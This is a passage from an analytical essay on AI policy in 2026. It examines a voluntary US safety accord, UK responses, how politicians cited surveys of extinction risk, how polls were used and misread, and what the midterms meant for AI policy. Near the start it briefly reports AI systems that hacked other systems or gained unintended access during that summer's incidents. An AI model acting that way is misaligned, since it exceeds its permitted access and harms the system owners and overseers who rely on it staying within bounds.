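The incidents seem to have influenced the accord of 29 September more than the thread did. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. The companies promised outside audits and independent oversight by their boards. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking other systems or gaining unintended access to them. These terms address that summer's failures. The accord contains nothing like the temporary ban on making models more capable that Coxon had thought might be necessary.

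Trump's policy was already voluntary oversight before September. Newsday reported that he had signed an order letting the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developers agreed. This is apparently the AI cybersecurity order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dates to June. The thread may still have added to the pressure for a public ceremony, but we can't separate its effect from the effects of the incidents or the approaching midterm elections.

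The British government did not adopt the ban either. In Ahmed (2026), *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, responded to the extinction warnings by calling for stronger defences. By 3 December, the government was promising to put AI safety at the top of the agenda during its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the written answer containing this promise, also records that the prime minister wants an international agreement on four "guardrails". The MPs and peers had asked him in September to use the presidency to pursue a treaty, so they got part of what they wanted. But the answer refers to new AI capabilities and security risks, and mentions neither their letter nor public opinion.

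### Researchers' estimates in speeches and bills

In January 2026, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, told the House that in a 2022 survey "a majority" of AI researchers had put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

Lord Strasburger's claim is right only if he meant the AI Impacts survey question that named loss of control as the cause of extinction or disempowerment, which drew the highest estimates. The median answer to that question was 10%, so at least half of respondents gave that figure or a higher one. The median was 5% on the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, so at most half can have answered 10% or more. On the general question about the long-run effects of AI, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an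 extremely bad outcome, just short of a majority. He also used the 2022 survey even though the results of a much larger one had been out for two years.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, used nearly the same number more carefully. He said some serious and knowledgeable people talked about risks of "10% or so", which is true and makes no claim about researchers in general. He opposed a one-sided moratorium because he was more worried about North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence first. Lord Strasburger, however, thought a moratorium and binding international rules were the only hope. They agreed fairly closely about the size of the risk, so correcting the survey figure would probably not have settled their disagreement.

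Lord Tarassenko, an independent member, gave the House a better idea of the range of views on how soon superintelligence might arrive. He placed Geoffrey Hinton at one end, the sceptical AI researcher Yann LeCun at the other, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in between.

Politicians in other debates quote very different numbers from Hinton. In Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025), the MP Iqbal Mohamed quotes him as putting existential risk at "more than 50%". Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from March 2026, quotes his "10 to 20 percent chance" in its findings. Hinton has given both figures, and has explained that the higher one is his own impression and the lower one allows for the opinions of less worried colleagues. A politician can therefore quote him accurately while choosing either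 a moderate figure or a much more alarming one.

The findings in Sanders's bill begin with a list of ten prominent people, and only Hinton gives a probability of extinction. Six of the others are included for what they said or planned about replacing workers, and the bill states the personal fortunes of five. The findings include no survey of researchers, so a legislator who read only them would not learn how common Hinton's view is among researchers.

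Campaign groups helped with several of these speeches and bills. Mohamed thanked members of PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, for helping him prepare, and told MPs to read the group's briefing. Two speakers in the Lords debate thanked ControlAI for its support. These groups can give politicians estimates of extinction risk directly, so changing news coverage or social-media feeds would not necessarily change the figures politicians use.

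### Polls as evidence of what voters want

Byrne claimed that public concern had "multiplied", but the evidence City AM reports from his letter consists of statements by people in the AI industry. "Multiplied" means that concern at least doubled. In YouGov's American series, concern about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 45% in the 13 months to April 2026. British opinion could have changed faster, but a resignation and two chief executives' warnings can't show that it did. Byrne may have judged how many people share a worry by how visible it is, an inference that news coverage invites.

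According to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*, Sanders called on Congress to listen to the public, citing surveys in which 70% thought AI was moving too fast and 97% wanted rules for AI safety. The first figure is close to the 64% in the later poll by the Associated Press and NORC. Sanders can use the second against somebody who wants no rules at all, but not as evidence for his own bill. A statement that 97% of people agree with must be broad enough to include both supporters of a total ban and people who would be satisfied with the companies' voluntary accord.

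A poll about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act itself came out on 9 September. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress had asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill, and that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. The thread by Coxon did not produce this support, because the results appeared the day after it and most or all of the interviews must have taken place before it.

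The 68% is more than twice the 30% who told Quinnipiac later that month that companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. Data for Progress asked about a single proposal, while Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down. Some supporters may also have had a narrower ban in mind, since many people would take "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond human ability. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

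Advocacy groups also collect polls to use in arguments about legislation. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists results on whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI. Nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state regulation, while 81% agreed that Congress should not ban state laws to protect children's safety and privacy online. Both results favour the states, but a lobbyist who quotes only the second makes opposition to a moratorium look about 20 points stronger.

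Sometimes a journalist is the one who connects a poll to a policy. Common Dreams reported in a headline that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" in the summary underneath. This placement is not evidence that he was responding to the poll, though readers might assume he was.

### How well officials know public opinion

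No one seems to have tested how accurately politicians or their staff estimate public opinion on AI, but older research on other subjects found large errors. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron compared 3,765 American state politicians' estimates of opinion in their districts with survey-based measures. On the nine issues studied, politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. One probable reason is that Republican voters were especially likely to contact their legislators.

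*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found that senior congressional staff also misjudged what constituents wanted. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made larger errors.

Officials' errors about AI may not lean in the same direction, since the public debate about AI does not follow the usual party lines. But they may have the same cause, which is that officials mistake the people they hear from for the people they represent. If so, a staff member who mostly meets with AI companies might underestimate support for regulation, while one who mostly meets with ControlAI might overestimate support for a ban. Researchers could test this by asking congressional staff to predict their constituents' answers to Quinnipiac's question about slowing or stopping AI.

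Better polling might not do much to help policymakers judge public opinion. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did, and they were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards.

National polls are also a poor guide to any one district. The House of Representatives has 435 districts, so a national sample of 1,100 people averages 2.5 people per district. Statistical models can estimate local opinion by combining a large survey with census data, but a representative who reads only the headline has to assume that the district resembles the country.

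### Two ways to misread one poll

The Argument's poll could lead an official to overestimate or underestimate voters' concern about AI. Of every 1,000 voters, about 270 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 60 put AI among their top two issues, but only about 20 were in both groups.

About 250 of the 270 considered other issues more important, so many of them might vote for a candidate who opposed a ban on superintelligence if they preferred that candidate's policy on prices. A senator who noticed the 270 could therefore be mistaken in concluding that more than a quarter of voters would reward a politician for banning it. Believing in a danger also doesn't commit someone to a particular remedy. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 30% wanted development to stop. Even if everyone who wanted it to stop was also concerned, 43 of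 the 73 points, or 59% of the concerned, did not choose to stop.

Many of the other 940 may have firm opinions about what Congress does about AI. Another senator might conclude from the 60 that the rest don't care, and not notice those opinions until an accident or an opponent's advertisement made AI the main subject of a campaign.

### The November 2026 midterms

The midterm elections on 3 November gave politicians new evidence of how much AI matters to voters. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mainly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Argument's low salience figure would lead us to expect this, even after two months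 of news about rogue AI and extinction.

The local ballot measures suggest that policymakers may also underestimate opposition to data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in ten states, almost all of which went against data centres. When reporters asked Trump in September whether his support for data centres could hurt Republicans, he answered that the companies would make communities "happy" about them. Voters who don't choose a senator on the basis of AI may still hold strong views on a data centre when they can vote on it directly. However, these votes were about electricity, water and pollution, so they are weak evidence about fear of extinction.

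Transformer also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favour AI safety did well. These results are weak evidence that voters punish candidates for siding with the industry, although politicians may draw that conclusion. The groups choose whom to support, and a Democratic landslide would have helped any group that had backed more Democrats. Researchers would have to compare similar candidates in similar districts to find out whether the groups' support mattered.

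Transformer judged that the election result made strong AI legislation much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. An election that voters decided mostly on other issues could therefore lead Congress to pass such a law.
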